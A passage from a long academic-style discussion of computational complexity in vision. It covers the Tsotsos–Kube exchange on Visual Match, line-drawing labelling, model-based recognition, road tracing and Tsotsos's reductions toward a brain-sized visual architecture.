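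The complaint is much weaker against the ranking, because a solver can use it without sorting anything. The solver picks a single cut-off c and selects each pixel whose correlation is more than c times its difference. All the pixels can be tested at once, each without information about the others. If the total difference of the selected pixels is too high, the solver raises the cut-off; if it is below the limit, the solver can lower it. In the example, any cut-off from 4 up to just under 12 selects the twenty pixels with a correlation of 98. With 256 shades, halving the range 32 times is enough to separate any two different ratios, and a rougher cut-off takes fewer halvings. Pixels tied exactly at the cut-off need some further rule. One shared signal that raises or lowers the threshold of many units would not be unusual in a nervous system, so "no biological counterpart" seems too strong.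 None of this is evidence that brains use the procedure, and whether it would fit within Feldman and Ballard's 100 steps depends on how quickly neurons could add up differences across the whole image.

The point about response times is a reason to think that people don't use the table, but it doesn't show how hard the problem is. The time needed to fill in the table depends on the number of pixels and the difference limit, whereas people's search times vary with how much the target resembles the distractors. Testing every subset doesn't match human response times either, and nobody takes that as evidence about the problem's difficulty.

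More seriously, the reply changes the claim. The theorem is about all possible algorithms together, so once Tsotsos excludes some as biologically implausible, it no longer supports the conclusion that the rest are slow. He would need a separate argument about the algorithms a brain can run, based on how many neurons it has, how precisely they signal and how they connect. *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* is explicitly limited to the complexity of problems, as distinct from that of particular algorithms, but its answer to Kube is about the complexity of particular algorithms.

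Kube's result also undermines Tsotsos's inference that the brain must be solving some other problem. If realistic instances are tractable, complexity is no reason to draw that conclusion, though there may be other good reasons, such as the crudeness of the correlation score.

Tsotsos also argues that a general solution must apply to every possible image, and that the number of possible images is impossibly large. There are 256 to the power n images with n pixels and 256 shades, but the table gives the exact answer for every one of them. He also describes the efficient methods that Kube pointed out as "not necessarily exact or optimal", which is true of the ranking but not of the table.

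Van Rooij reviewed the exchange in her dissertation and sided with Kube on the main point. She considers Tsotsos's 1990 statement that bottom-up matching inherently requires computation exponential in the number of pixels to be refuted. According to her, Tsotsos admitted in his reply that the statement left out a good deal, but said he had thought it a good way to explain the point to readers outside computer science. She sympathizes with that motive but is not persuaded. She also stresses that O(nθ) and O(n²λ) are not polynomial running times, so the NP-hardness result still holds.

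Van Rooij herself reads Visual Match as fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that the running time may grow steeply with one chosen parameter but only polynomially with the rest of the input. Here the parameter can be either θ or λ, so matching is feasible for any number of pixels as long as one of them is small. She argues throughout her dissertation that this is the right standard for theories of cognition, because a problem that is NP-hard in general may be manageable for creatures if the parameter is small in the inputs they encounter. Visual Match is poorly suited to an argument that seeing is intractable, because it and Knapsack are the only NP-hard problems in her dissertation that are not strongly NP-hard.

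### Is Visual Match the right problem?

In this objection, Kube takes the definition of Visual Match as given. But the definition may not capture what a visual system does when it compares an image with a target, and the reasons for doubting it have different implications.

Visual Match is easier than real matching in one respect, because the target is already at the right place, size and angle. Trying a limited set of other places, sizes and angles increases the work by only a tolerable factor. That factor can be much larger for an object that can change shape, like a cat, because each part may move in its own way and the possible poses multiply.

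In another respect, Visual Match is harder than it needs to be. It allows scattered sets of pixels, although most visible parts of objects come in patches, and its score ignores how the pixels relate to one another. The totals can be identical whether one leg of the Y disappears behind a post or the same number of pixels fade at random across the figure. A person would attribute the missing leg to an obstacle and the scattered gaps to noise.

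The restriction on using the target is the hardest part to justify. Both the table and the ranking use each pixel's correlation and difference separately, which breaks Tsotsos's strict rule against looking inside the matching function. Under that rule, Kube's objection does not apply, however small the measurements are. But it's hard to see why a visual system would compute the match at every pixel and then be unable to use the results. Comparing two images pixel by pixel also uses the whole target, so a visual system with no knowledge of the target could not perform Visual Match at all.

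Relations between pixels can also make the problem hard. Kube's table works because each pixel adds the same amount regardless of which others are chosen, so the solver only needs to track how much of the budget its earlier choices used. If the chosen pixels must form one connected region, the choices are no longer independent, and the problem becomes hard again even for images made only of zeros and ones.

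Suppose that every pixel of the test image has the value 1, while the goal image has 1 at k scattered dots and 0 everywhere else. Each dot the solver includes adds 1 to the correlation only, and each other pixel adds 1 to the difference only. With a correlation goal of k, the solver has to include every dot. This is trivial in the original problem, because the solver can choose just the dots. If the region must be connected, the solver also has to join the dots through at most θ other pixels. This is the rectilinear Steiner tree problem, which is to connect points on a square grid with the shortest possible network. Michael Garey and David Johnson proved in 1977 that it is NP-complete, and it remains so on grids small enough to write out in full as images. This version of Visual Match is therefore strongly NP-hard, and it stays hard even if the brightness of the pixels is restricted.

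A fence in front of a cat breaks the visible cat into separate strips, so a rule that requires a single region would be a poor way to recognise the cat. Still, the example limits what follows from Kube's objection. He showed that the problem in Tsotsos's theorem is easy for realistic pixel values, not that every sensible definition of matching is easy.

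## Which other problems in vision are hard, and when do they become easy?

*Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* lists several hard problems that researchers have found in vision besides Visual Match, including interpreting line drawings, training shallow neural networks and planning where to put a camera to search for an object. Tsotsos takes the list as a sign that his conclusion was sensible. Line drawings are the best test of this, because Kube's objection was about the size of the numbers in an image, and the line-drawing problem has no numbers.

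### Labelling the lines

A line drawing of solid, flat-faced blocks shows only their visible edges, with no shading. To interpret it, a viewer has to work out what kind of edge each line stands for. In 1971 David Huffman and Maxwell Clowes each published a scheme that gives every line one of four labels. A convex edge sticks out towards the viewer, like the near edge of a box. A concave edge is a valley, like the line where a wall meets the floor. A boundary edge has only one of its two faces in view and hides whatever lies behind it. Boundaries need two labels because the visible face can be on either side of the line.

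If exactly three faces meet at every corner, lines can meet in only four ways. An L junction joins two lines. A Y junction joins three lines with no angle above 180 degrees, and an arrow junction joins three with one angle above 180 degrees. A T junction appears where one edge disappears behind another. Solid corners permit very few combinations of labels. The three lines of an arrow junction could have 4³ = 64 combinations, but only three of these can come from a real corner:

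- the middle line is convex and the outer two are boundaries
- the middle line is convex and the outer two are concave
- the middle line is concave and the outer two are convex

The usual drawing of a cube has nine lines, each with four possible labels, which gives 4⁹ = 262,144 combinations. A Y junction in the middle marks the nearest corner, and arrow and L junctions alternate around the six-sided outline. If the cube floats in space, all six outline edges are boundaries with the cube on the inner side. These include the outer lines of each arrow junction, so its middle line must be convex. The three middle lines meet at the Y junction, where three convex edges are allowed, so the drawing is fully labelled. Without the assumption that the cube floats, exactly four labellings satisfy the rules. They correspond to a cube that is floating, standing on a floor, or fixed to a wall behind it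 on the left or on the right.

### No numbers, but still NP-complete

In the cube, each decision settles the next, but in a larger drawing a label may lead to a contradiction only many junctions later. Lefteris Kirousis and Christos Papadimitriou proved in *The complexity of recognizing polyhedral scenes* (1988) that deciding whether a drawing has any consistent labelling is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether any set of solid objects could have produced the drawing. The two questions differ because some drawings satisfy every junction rule but still depict nothing possible, for instance when two flat faces would have to meet along two different lines. Both results hold even if only three faces meet at each corner and the scene has no shadows or cracks.

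The proof translates logical formulas into drawings, so the case for hardness does survive without Visual Match.

Although line labelling is NP-complete, it can be solved in less than exponential time. A line drawing is a flat network whose lines meet only at junctions. Such a network can always be split into two sizeable parts by cutting a number of lines roughly proportional to the square root of the number of junctions, n. A solver can try every combination of labels on the cut lines and handle the two parts separately, splitting each of them again in the same way. This takes about 2 to the power c√n steps, where c is a constant, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. For large drawings, this is also faster than anything OpenAI's October 2026 algorithm for satisfiability could offer, so that result doesn't make line labelling easier.

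Restrictions on the scene make the problem easier still. Kirousis and Papadimitriou found a polynomial-time method for scenes in which every face is perpendicular to one of three fixed axes, as in a city of aligned rectangular buildings. *On Effectively Labeling Planar Projections of Polyhedra*, by Kirousis, gives an algorithm for more general scenes that runs in linear time if one line at each Y junction is known not to be a boundary. The drawing often provides this information, because the middle line of an arrow junction is never a boundary and may also be a line of a Y junction. All three lines of the cube's Y junction are middle lines of arrow junctions.

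If the drawing leaves k of its Y junctions unsettled, a solver can guess one of the three lines at each and run the algorithm once for each combination of guesses, at most 3ᵏ times. Ten unsettled junctions would take at most 59,049 runs, however large the rest of the drawing is. Labelling is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in k, the property that van Rooij looks for in a theory of cognition. Kirousis had the impression that k is very small, if not zero, for most natural images. He suggested this might be why David Waltz's earlier method, which repeatedly removes labels that conflict with a neighbouring junction, usually ran fast despite an exponential worst case.

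Extra detail can make a line drawing harder to interpret in the worst case but less ambiguous on average. *The Interpretation of Line Drawings with Contrast Failure and Shadows* (Cooper, 2001) studies drawings of curved objects in which some lines may be missing because two surfaces look equally bright. Labelling these drawings is NP-complete because of the shadows, not the missing lines. Cooper also proved that shadows make the drawings less ambiguous on average. A shadow adds lines to label, but it also carries information about where the surfaces are.

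### Drawings of random scenes

In 1998, Pietro Parodi and colleagues published measurements of how hard it is to label typical drawings, work that Solbach and colleagues describe and build on. Parodi's group generated the scenes first so that the drawings would be random but physically possible. Their program passes random planes through a sphere, finds the lines where two planes cross and the points where three do, and works out which polyhedra these enclose. It then randomly chooses which polyhedra to include in the scene. Projecting the visible edges onto a flat surface gives a drawing that must have a consistent labelling, and the task is to find one.

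Parodi's group tried several search methods. Blind depth-first search labels one line at a time and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Its median running time grew exponentially with the size of the drawing. With an informed search, guided by knowledge of this kind of scene, the median grew linearly with the number of junctions, although running times varied more from drawing to drawing as the drawings got larger. Solbach and colleagues suggest that the median was so low because hard components, which can be constructed on purpose, rarely turn up in random scenes.

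Labelling is still hard in the worst case even if every drawing depicts a real scene. Among the drawings that Kirousis and Papadimitriou used in their proof, any that has a consistent labelling also depicts a real scene. If a method could always label drawings of real scenes within a known polynomial time, running it for that long on one of these drawings would show whether a consistent labelling exists, which is an NP-complete problem. The random scenes were easier because hard cases were rare among them.

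The experiment is weak evidence for Solbach and colleagues' view that this kind of guidance is a major mechanism of attention. The exponential time came from blind depth-first search, which is a poor method. The knowledge that helped was about the whole class of scenes, so a visual system could build it in permanently, without having to select one part of an image over another or change its processing from one task to the next.

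### Which edges belong to the object?

Selection plays a more direct role in matching a stored model to an image. Suppose a system has stored the edges of a stapler and has to find the stapler on a desk. It can pair each image edge with a model edge and check that the distances and angles between the image edges match those between the model edges. In 1990 Eric Grimson of MIT analysed a search of this kind, which builds up a match one image edge at a time and abandons it at the first disagreement. If all the image edges come from the stapler, wrong pairings soon produce a disagreement, and the expected work grows only quadratically with the number of edges. If some come from pens and papers, the expected work is exponential in the number of edges that really belong to the stapler.

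A search that allows for clutter must let an image edge match nothing. Any part of the correct match then passes every check too, with the remaining edges treated as clutter. If the object is a stapler and 30 of the image edges belong to it, the correct match contains 2³⁰ partial matches, more than a billion, and an exhaustive search goes through them all.

So it would help to pick out the edges that probably come from one object before trying to recognise it. Grimson analysed one way of doing this, the Hough transform, in which each pairing of an image edge with a model edge votes for the positions of the object that would explain it. Searching only the positions with many votes makes the problem much smaller in practice, but still exponential.

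This is a better argument for selecting first than the one from Visual Match, since it concerns ordinary clutter and the expected amount of computation. But, as *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* notes, Grimson's paper is about the complexity of algorithms, not problems, and other algorithms avoid the explosion. For a flat, rigid shape of known size, two matched points fix its position and angle. With 20 points in the model and 100 in the image, there are fewer than two million ways to match two points. A computer can test every resulting placement against the rest of the image, and the work grows only polynomially with clutter.

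The same pattern appears in robust fitting, the problem of finding the line, surface or camera movement that agrees with as many measurements as possible when some are wrong. Tat-Jun Chin, Zhipeng Cai and Frank Neumann proved in 2018 that this is NP-hard in general. The difficulty comes from models with many adjustable parameters, and for any fixed number of parameters an exact answer takes polynomial time. In practice, programs often guess the answer from a few measurements picked at random. If half of a large set of points lie on a line, two points picked at random both lie on it about a quarter of the time, so 17 tries have a more than 99 per cent chance of including such a pair.

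Recognition also becomes harder as the library of object models grows. Shvaytser and Kulkarni (1991), in *Computational Limitations of Model Based Recognition*, showed that the complexity of identifying and locating the objects in an image depends very heavily on the size of that library. Looking for each object separately would only multiply the work by the number of models, so the hardness presumably lies in deciding which combination of objects accounts for the data.

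### Cutting an image into parts

To select an object's data, a system must first find the object's region, and this step, called segmentation, can be hard too. A common approach is to choose the split between object and background that makes their average brightness differ most, taking the size of each part into account. This is easy if the object can be any set of pixels, because the best split puts everything brighter than some cut-off on one side, and with 256 shades there are only 255 cut-offs to try. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Optimization-Based Image Segmentation*, the problem becomes NP-hard if the object must form one connected region. It can again be solved in polynomial time if the object must also occupy a single unbroken stretch of every column of pixels it crosses.

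Requiring a connected region made Visual Match hard too, even with small numbers. Knowledge about objects therefore doesn't automatically simplify a problem. Knowing that most objects are connected is useful, but a solver that strictly requires connectedness may have a harder search than one that ignores it.

Segmentation can also be easy despite a huge number of possible answers. A recording of 100 moments can be cut into segments in 2⁹⁹ ways, but it has only 5,050 possible segments. If the quality of a division is the sum of its segments' scores, a table like Kube's finds the best division after considering each segment once. Federico Adolfi, Todd Wareham and van Rooij studied segmentation as a step in understanding speech, music and events. They examined the assumption that a large number of possible answers makes it hard, and proved results about its difficulty that go against common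 intuition.

### When the evidence runs out

Images can also be hard because they don't contain enough information. Alan Yuille and James Coughlan, at the Smith-Kettlewell Eye Research Institute in San Francisco, studied this by asking when a program can trace a road through an aerial photograph. At each step the program chooses among Q directions, so a road of N steps has Qᴺ possible paths. An edge detector gives a reading at each position, and the probabilities of its readings differ on and off the road. The program scores a path by how road-like the readings along it are and how plausible its turns are.

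Yuille and Coughlan, in *Convergence Rates of Algorithms for Visual Search*, analysed a program that extends the most promising path and regularly discards paths whose latest stretch scores badly. They proved that its expected running time is proportional to N, with high probability of success, provided that a quantity K is above zero. Apart from small corrections,

K = D − H

where D is the evidence that the detector supplies at each step and H is the uncertainty about where the road goes next, both in bits. To calculate D, take each possible report, multiply its probability on the road by the base-2 logarithm of how many times more likely it is on the road than off it, and add up the results. The number of plausible false paths grows by a factor of about 2ᴴ per step, while the chance that any one of them looks as good as the road shrinks by about 2ᴰ. If K is positive, good-looking false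 paths die out as the road gets longer. If it is negative, they multiply until the real road is lost among them.

The table below applies the formula to a road with three possible directions at each step. A detector with 80 per cent accuracy fires at 80 per cent of positions on the road and 20 per cent of positions off it. "Very straight" means the road continues straight 98 per cent of the time and turns each way 1 per cent of the time.

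| Detector accuracy | What the program knows about the road | D | H | K | Can it find the road? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | nothing | 3.82 | 1.58 | 2.24 | yes |
| 80% | nothing | 1.20 | 1.58 | −0.38 | no |
| 80% | it is very straight | 1.20 | 0.16 | 1.04 | yes |
| 60% | it is very straight | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.04 | no |

*High-Level and Generic Models for Visual Search* (Yuille and Coughlan, 1999) names three regimes: easy, challenging and ultra. In the easy regime, a general-purpose model of roads is enough. The challenging regime requires a model of the particular type of road, and for a very straight road it covers the middle two rows of the table. In the ultra regime, no model works. A stricter criterion in the paper, which also allows for unlucky detector reports along the road itself, gives the same answers for all four rows.

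When there is little clutter, a general model can even be the better choice. Yuille and Coughlan compared wiggly "English" roads with "Roman" roads, which have long straight sections and occasional sharp turns. A program that may be given either type can use one general model to find the road and then work out its type, which can be faster than searching once for each type. When there is too much clutter, the general model finds the wrong path, and the program needs a model of the specific type from the start. They suggest that people face this situation when they look at the well-known picture of a Dalmatian among black and white blotches.

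These results support a role for top-down knowledge, but not because the search is intractable. Yuille and Coughlan's simulations used dynamic programming, the technique behind Kube's table, and found the highest-scoring path in every regime. In the ultra regime that path was wrong, so a faster computer would not have helped. The proof of linear time also simplifies the problem by assuming that the program is given the road's starting point and that a path that leaves the road never rejoins it.

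### Quick and imperfect answers

People interpret some line drawings so fast that they seem to have no time for a careful search for a consistent labelling. In *Preattentive Recovery of Three-Dimensional Orientation From Line Drawings*, Enns and Rensink (1991) ran seven visual search experiments with line drawings as targets and distractors. Participants detected arrow and Y junctions rapidly, both alone and within drawings of rectangular blocks, but were considerably slower with T junctions. *The Influence of Line Relations on Visual Search* also reports that search is rapid when the arrow and Y junctions fit corners whose surfaces meet at right angles.

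The junctions seem to matter because of the solid shape they suggest. *The Rapid Recovery of Three-Dimensional Structure from Line Drawings* (Rensink, 1992) shows a display in which a block that slants upwards stands out almost immediately among other blocks. Turning the page upside down makes it harder to find, although every line and angle is the same. Small changes to how the lines meet eliminate the advantage.

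*The Analysis of Resource-limited Vision Systems* (Rensink and Provan, 1991) describes Enns and Rensink's explanation, in which the visual system assigns every junction of three lines its most likely three-dimensional interpretation, all at once, and then compares each interpretation with those at neighbouring junctions. The number of steps is the same however many junctions there are. The result can be wrong, because the most likely interpretation of a junction is not always the true one and nothing checks the drawing as a whole.

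Rensink and Provan argue that early vision must work in some such way because labelling is NP-complete. That is not a strong reason, since an informed search turned out to handle typical drawings easily. The time limit is a better reason. A method that needs one step per junction is fast by the standards of complexity theory, but at five milliseconds a step it would take half a second to label 100 junctions. Rensink and Provan point out that extra processors may not help much, citing Simon Kasif's result that problems of this type are inherently sequential.

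Rensink's thesis develops the idea into a full theory. It splits the problem into four simpler ones that separate streams of processing can solve in parallel: which edges are boundaries, which are convex, whether each edge slopes towards or away from the viewer, and how steeply. The result is generally an approximation. But if all corners are rectangular and the drawing has no perspective, the streams can recover all four properties correctly in time proportional to the logarithm of the drawing's size.

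Not all experiments have shown that line drawings are so easy to search. Sun and Perona, in *Preattentive perception of elementary three-dimensional shapes*, found that people could process certain shaded shapes in parallel and in under 80 milliseconds if the shading fitted a solid object lit from above. With unshaded line drawings of the same shapes, people had to go through the items one at a time. The labelling problem also leaves out shading, so some of its difficulty may come from missing information that ordinary images provide.

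## How can the problem of vision be reduced to fit a brain?

Enns and Rensink's model interprets line drawings quickly because it gives up any guarantee of a correct answer. Tsotsos tried something similar for vision as a whole. He wrote down how much computation the crudest possible way of seeing would require, then looked for changes that would reduce it to an amount a brain could handle. *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* compares this to designing the first ever visual system.

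### The cost of trying everything

Before any reduction, the problem takes O(P² × 2ᴾ × 2ᴹ) operations, where P is the number of pixels or photoreceptors and M is the number of kinds of feature, such as colour, texture and shape. A designer who knows nothing about the target has to consider all 2ᴾ subsets of the pixels and, for each one, all 2ᴹ subsets of the features, since any of them might matter. Computing the match for one such combination takes on the order of P² operations in the worst case.

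Some of these factors are arbitrary. P² is higher than necessary, because adding up the correlations and differences in Visual Match takes only about P steps. The factor 2ᴹ is right only if the same features matter across the whole image. If the choice of features could differ from pixel to pixel, the factor would be 2 to the power P × M.

The formula describes how much computation one very bad method needs. Tsotsos does not offer it as a proven lower bound, and Kube's table already does far better on Visual Match. The reductions that follow therefore show where a designer starting from brute force could save work, but not how much easier the brain's problem is than the original one. Tsotsos follows the advice in Garey and Johnson's textbook on NP-completeness to attack the variables in the exponents first.

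### Fewer places to look

The largest reduction comes from replacing 2ᴾ, the number of subsets of pixels. Most objects occupy one compact region, so Tsotsos considers only compact patches of the image. Each patch is the receptive field of some unit, the region of the image that influences that unit. A field can be centred on any of the P pixels, and in a square image it can have about √P different widths, which gives P × √P = P¹·⁵ fields. A 10 × 10 image has 1,000 fields, compared with 1.27 × 10³⁰ subsets of pixels.

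Tsotsos describes these fields as contiguous, but contiguity alone would still leave too many of them. In a 10 × 10 image, for example, every other row plus one column linking those rows forms a connected region. Each of the remaining 45 pixels touches this region, so adding any selection of them keeps it connected. The image therefore has at least 2⁴⁵ connected regions, about 35 trillion. The number falls to P¹·⁵ only because all the fields have the same shape, such as a square or a disc, and they differ just in position and size.

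The restriction can also change the answer. In the 5 × 5 example with the noisy upside-down Y, only two rectangles reach the correlation goal of 100: the whole image and its bottom four rows. Their differences, 10 and 6, both exceed the limit of 4, so the answer is "no", whereas Visual Match gave "yes". Tsotsos had accepted in 1989 that some generality would have to be given up. For scattered things that people can also recognise, such as constellations and flocks of birds, he suggests slower methods, like comparing whole images or piecing together matches from several fields.

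The cost is now P² × P¹·⁵ = P³·⁵, multiplied by 2ᴹ for the features. It no longer grows exponentially with P, but P is still large. *A Focus on Selection for Fixation* (Tsotsos, Kotseruba and Wloka, 2016) gives the number of fibres in the human optic nerve as 770,000 to 1.7 million, so a million is a reasonable value for what reaches the brain. The retina has about 92 million rods and 4.6 million cones, so the eye has already condensed its input. Leaving features aside, a million pixels would still require 10²¹ steps.

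Pyramids, which are stacks of increasingly coarse layers like Uhr's recognition cones, reduce P. If each layer is half as wide as the one below, the top layer of a pyramid with five layers above a 1,000 × 1,000 image has about 31 × 31 locations, or roughly a thousand. Searching it takes 1,000³·⁵ steps, about 3 × 10¹⁰. All the layers above the image together add only a third as many locations as the image has. However, the top layer may only indicate where to start. A task that needs fine detail has to continue the search in the lower layers, which takes more steps than the 3 × 10¹⁰ counted here.

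Selection reduces the number of fields. A thousand locations have about 32,000 fields of different sizes, and a system that examines only 100 needs about 10⁸ steps. But if none of the 100 contains the target, the system has to select again, and in the worst case it examines every field. Selection therefore saves work only to the extent that something indicates which fields to try first. It also forces the system to do in sequence what it might otherwise have done at once.

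The table below shows the cost for a million-pixel image, without the factor for features.

| What the system searches | Formula | Steps | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every subset of the pixels | P² × 2ᴾ | a number with 301,042 digits | beyond any comparison |
| Every local field in the image | P³·⁵ | 10²¹ | 32,000 years |
| Every field in a top layer of 1,000 locations | P′³·⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 32 seconds |
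| 100 fields in that layer | 100 × P′² | 10⁸ | 0.1 seconds |

### Fewer features to compare

All of these figures must be multiplied by 2ᴹ, where M is the number of kinds of feature. With 20 kinds, 2ᴹ is about a million. If only five are present in the image or relevant to the task, the factor drops to 2⁵ = 32. Tsotsos infers that a visual system should keep its features in separate maps, so that it can leave the irrelevant ones out of a computation. A system that stored only combinations, such as "red, vertical and moving left", could not ignore colour so easily.

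Knowledge of the task reduces the other terms in the formula rather than being a separate term. For example, someone looking for a red cup on a table can ignore most features and most of the room. In the extreme case, where the system knows exactly which pixels to compare, matching takes linear time. The original formula also included N, the number of stored object models. Arranging the models in a hierarchy reduces the search through them to roughly log N steps, so a million models would take about 20 steps if each step ruled out half of those remaining. Tsotsos later dropped N because it doesn't change the nature of the problem.

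He gives the final complexity as O(2ᴹ′ × P′³·⁵), where M′ is the number of relevant features. He also uses P′ for the number of selected fields, but the formula makes sense only if P′ is the number of locations in the layer that the system searches.

If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons carried out one step of the search in each of Feldman and Ballard's 100 time steps, the brain would complete 8.6 × 10¹² steps. Ignoring features, that is enough to search a layer of 70 × 70 locations but not one of 71 × 71. With 1,000 locations, it is enough for up to eight relevant features. No real brain could devote every neuron to one search or divide the work so perfectly, so the formula fits a brain only if the top layer is quite coarse, the relevant features are few, or the system examines a small share of the fields.

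Most of the reduction comes from fixed parts of the design, which are the same for every image and task. Local fields remove the exponential dependence on P, and the pyramid reduces the computation by a further factor of about 30 billion. The adjustable parts, which Tsotsos counts as attention, reduce it much less in this example, by a factor of about 300 for selecting fields and 33,000 for ignoring features.

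### The most power for the least cost

Many designs would fit within the brain's resources. To choose among them, Tsotsos proposed the principle of maximum power and minimum cost, which ranks them by what they can do and what they need to do it. *Analyzing vision at the complexity level* uses the minimum-cost part of the principle to rule out a large class of solutions.

Wiring gives a simple example of how such a ranking might work. A layer of a million units would need 10¹² connections if each unit received input from every one of a million pixels, but only 10⁸, a ten-thousandth as many, if each received input from a 10 × 10 patch. For compact objects smaller than a patch, the local design can perform the same task.

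According to Tsotsos, the best design is compatible with the known architecture of the human visual system. Rensink and Provan list three features of the cortex that his analysis recovers. The first is a small number of physically separate maps, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the image. The second is the arrangement of processors in columns. The third is coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a broad range of values, so a precise value has to come from comparing several units.

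This match is less impressive because Tsotsos chose the design partly for its agreement with the cortex, so some agreement was inevitable. Other researchers, including van Rooij, have used intractability results to look for better definitions of a problem. *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* says a major difference in Tsotsos's approach is that his search also had to be consistent with what was known about the brain's anatomy and physiology.

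Much of that anatomy was familiar by 1987. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had described local receptive fields and a hierarchy of cells in the visual cortex in the 1960s, and Uhr had based his recognition cones on neural systems in 1972. Tsotsos later remarked that none of his conclusions were in common use at the time, but that is hard to accept for local receptive fields and hierarchy.

Tsotsos also revised the design to fit the anatomy, although the complexity formula did not require it. A single pyramid has one route from bottom to top, but many routes link the visual areas of the cortex, as Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen described in 1991. Tsotsos replaced the pyramid with a lattice of pyramids, in which paths may branch and rejoin as long as no layer has more locations than a layer below it on the same path.

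The same anatomy can follow from other premises. Receptive fields get larger away from the centre of gaze, and some theorists derive this from the need to recognise an object at any position and size after seeing only a few examples. That argument is about how much a system has to learn, not how long it takes to search.

The formula for the amount of computation gives good reason to expect that a brain that compares patches exhaustively will restrict the patches, the resolution and the features, but little reason to expect pyramids in particular. The cut-off procedure for Visual Match, for instance, works on the full-resolution image and never searches through patches.

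A prediction that went against expert opinion would be better evidence than a match with known anatomy. Tsotsos predicted in 1988 that attending to something suppresses the processing of its surroundings, and two years later Francis Crick and Christof Koch argued that the brain could not do this. But the prediction comes from Selective Tuning, Tsotsos's model of attention, and specifically from the way it corrects the problems that pyramids cause.

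### What a pyramid does to the signal

The table below shows a small example of the damage. Its bottom row is an image nine pixels wide, with one bright speck at position 2 and a wider, dimmer patch at positions 6 to 8. Each unit in the middle layer adds up the three values beneath it, and each unit in the top layer does the same with the middle layer. To keep the arithmetic simple, the layers get coarser only by blurring.

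| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top layer | – | – | 12 | 10 | 12 | 24 | 28 | – | – |
| Middle layer | – | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | – |
| Image | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

**Blurring** happens because each pixel feeds several units. The pixel at position 5 influences three units in the middle layer and all five in the top layer, so it is hard to tell from a top-layer response exactly where its cause lies.

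**Crosstalk** happens where the signals from two items meet. The top unit at position 4 has a response of 10, of which 6 comes from the speck and 4 from the edge of the patch, but these two parts can't be recovered from the total alone.

**Context** is a problem because a large receptive field takes in an item's surroundings as well as the item. The top unit at position 7 covers positions 5 to 9, so a bright pixel at position 5 would change the unit's response even if the patch stayed the same.

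**The boundary problem** is that units near the edge of the image lack a full set of inputs, so the layers shrink, for example from nine units to seven to five. In a 100 × 100 image, five layers of fields 11 pixels wide would leave only the central 50 × 50, a quarter of the area. Artificial networks commonly avoid this by padding the edge of the image with invented values, which Tsotsos says has no counterpart in biology.

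**Routing** is the problem of connecting the strongest response at the top with the part of the image that caused it. Suppose a system starts from the brightest pixel, the speck, and moves up to the strongest unit it can reach at each layer. It ends at the top unit at position 3, with a response of 12, and misses the response of 28 at position 7. Starting from the 28 and moving down works better. The strongest middle unit beneath it is the 12 at position 7, and all three pixels beneath that unit belong to the patch. This downward search can't leave positions 5 to 9, because only those pixels feed the top unit at position 7. Selective Tuning searches downward in a similar way.

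Starting the search at the top guarantees only that it ends somewhere inside the winning unit's field. If the field contains two items, the system still needs a way to choose between them. Looking at several top units at once does not solve this, because their fields overlap. The top units at positions 5 and 7 share three of their five pixels, so their responses are not independent evidence.

Tsotsos says that only the boundary problem loses information and that the other problems only mix signals. That can be true if the top layer has enough kinds of unit at each location, but not in general if each location summarises a thousand pixels with a handful of numbers. Elsewhere in the same paper, he lists the loss of location information as an effect of pyramids.

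The mixing is considerable in the human brain. Measurements by Kendrick Kay and colleagues in 2013, which Tsotsos reproduces, show that receptive fields get larger from one visual area to the next and, within each area, with distance from the centre of gaze. A single field 20 degrees from the centre in one of the higher areas covers many of the fields in the first visual area of the cortex. Tsotsos suspects that experiments often miss the resulting interference because they use simple, widely spaced items close to the centre of gaze.

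Mixed signals may still be usable. In 2005, Chou Hung and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity of small groups of neurons in a high-level visual area of macaques. It could identify an object and its category from as little as 12.5 milliseconds of activity, and could also tell roughly where the object was. So a visual system could, in principle, learn to interpret the mixture instead of cleaning it up. Tsotsos doubts that this would work for crowded natural scenes or for tasks that need precise positions. The macaque result is weak evidence against his view, since it covers only coarse position.

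Interference also limits how a brain could send signals back down the visual hierarchy. *A model of thalamo-cortical interaction for incremental binding in mental contour-tracing* (2025) examines how the visual system might follow a curve. One option was to inject an attentional signal at the top of the hierarchy and let it travel down to the target, but this failed when a nearby distractor interfered with the target's representation. The paper suggests that the problem might disappear if the units represented enough different features, because two items would then rarely activate the same units. That remedy would add to the feature-related computation that Tsotsos tries to reduce.

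### No single best design

Rensink and Provan accept much of Tsotsos's analysis but not the idea that it should lead to one best architecture. They begin with the example of a wildcat, which has to see well enough and quickly enough to catch prey and escape predators. They argue that any visual process could be carried out by a range of systems, which make different trade-offs between the quality of the result and the resources used. To explain a visual process, one has to say which trade-off it makes and why.

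Rensink and Provan distinguish the limitations a system faces from the constraints it adopts to cope with them. Marr had considered only limits on information. An image does not determine the shape of the scene behind it, so a visual system has to assume something about the world, for instance that surfaces are mostly smooth. Rensink and Provan add limits on time and space, which lead a system to restrict its methods as well as its assumptions. They also add physical limits on matter and energy.

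A system can save some resources without losing quality. It can work in parallel where the task allows, and it can use more memory to save time. For example, a 1983 program by Chris Goad worked out the possible poses of an object in advance so that it could determine the viewpoint faster. Knowledge about particular objects may also help, if the system can load it into the early stages of processing when needed.

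If that is not enough, the system has to sacrifice some quality. It can take in less by replacing the image with coarser patterns. It can output less by reporting only which of two surfaces is nearer instead of the depth at every point. Or it can keep all the detail in its input and output and accept more mistakes, which is how Rensink and Provan describe the rapid interpretation of line drawings.

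On their account, Tsotsos's reductions mix the two kinds of saving. Hierarchical coding reduces the resources needed without harming performance. Considering only compact, uniform patches takes advantage of how objects in the world tend to look, but the problem still requires too much computation. The system throws information away only after these steps, by lowering the spatial resolution and limiting how many properties it considers at once.

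The principle of maximum power and minimum cost provides no way to weigh power against cost. Halving the width of a pyramid's top layer leaves a quarter as many locations, which reduces the computation needed for the search by a factor of 4³·⁵ = 128 but makes the picture coarser. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the animal needs detail and how much it needs speed. The principle can rule out a design that is both less powerful than another and needs more computation, but usually many designs will remain.

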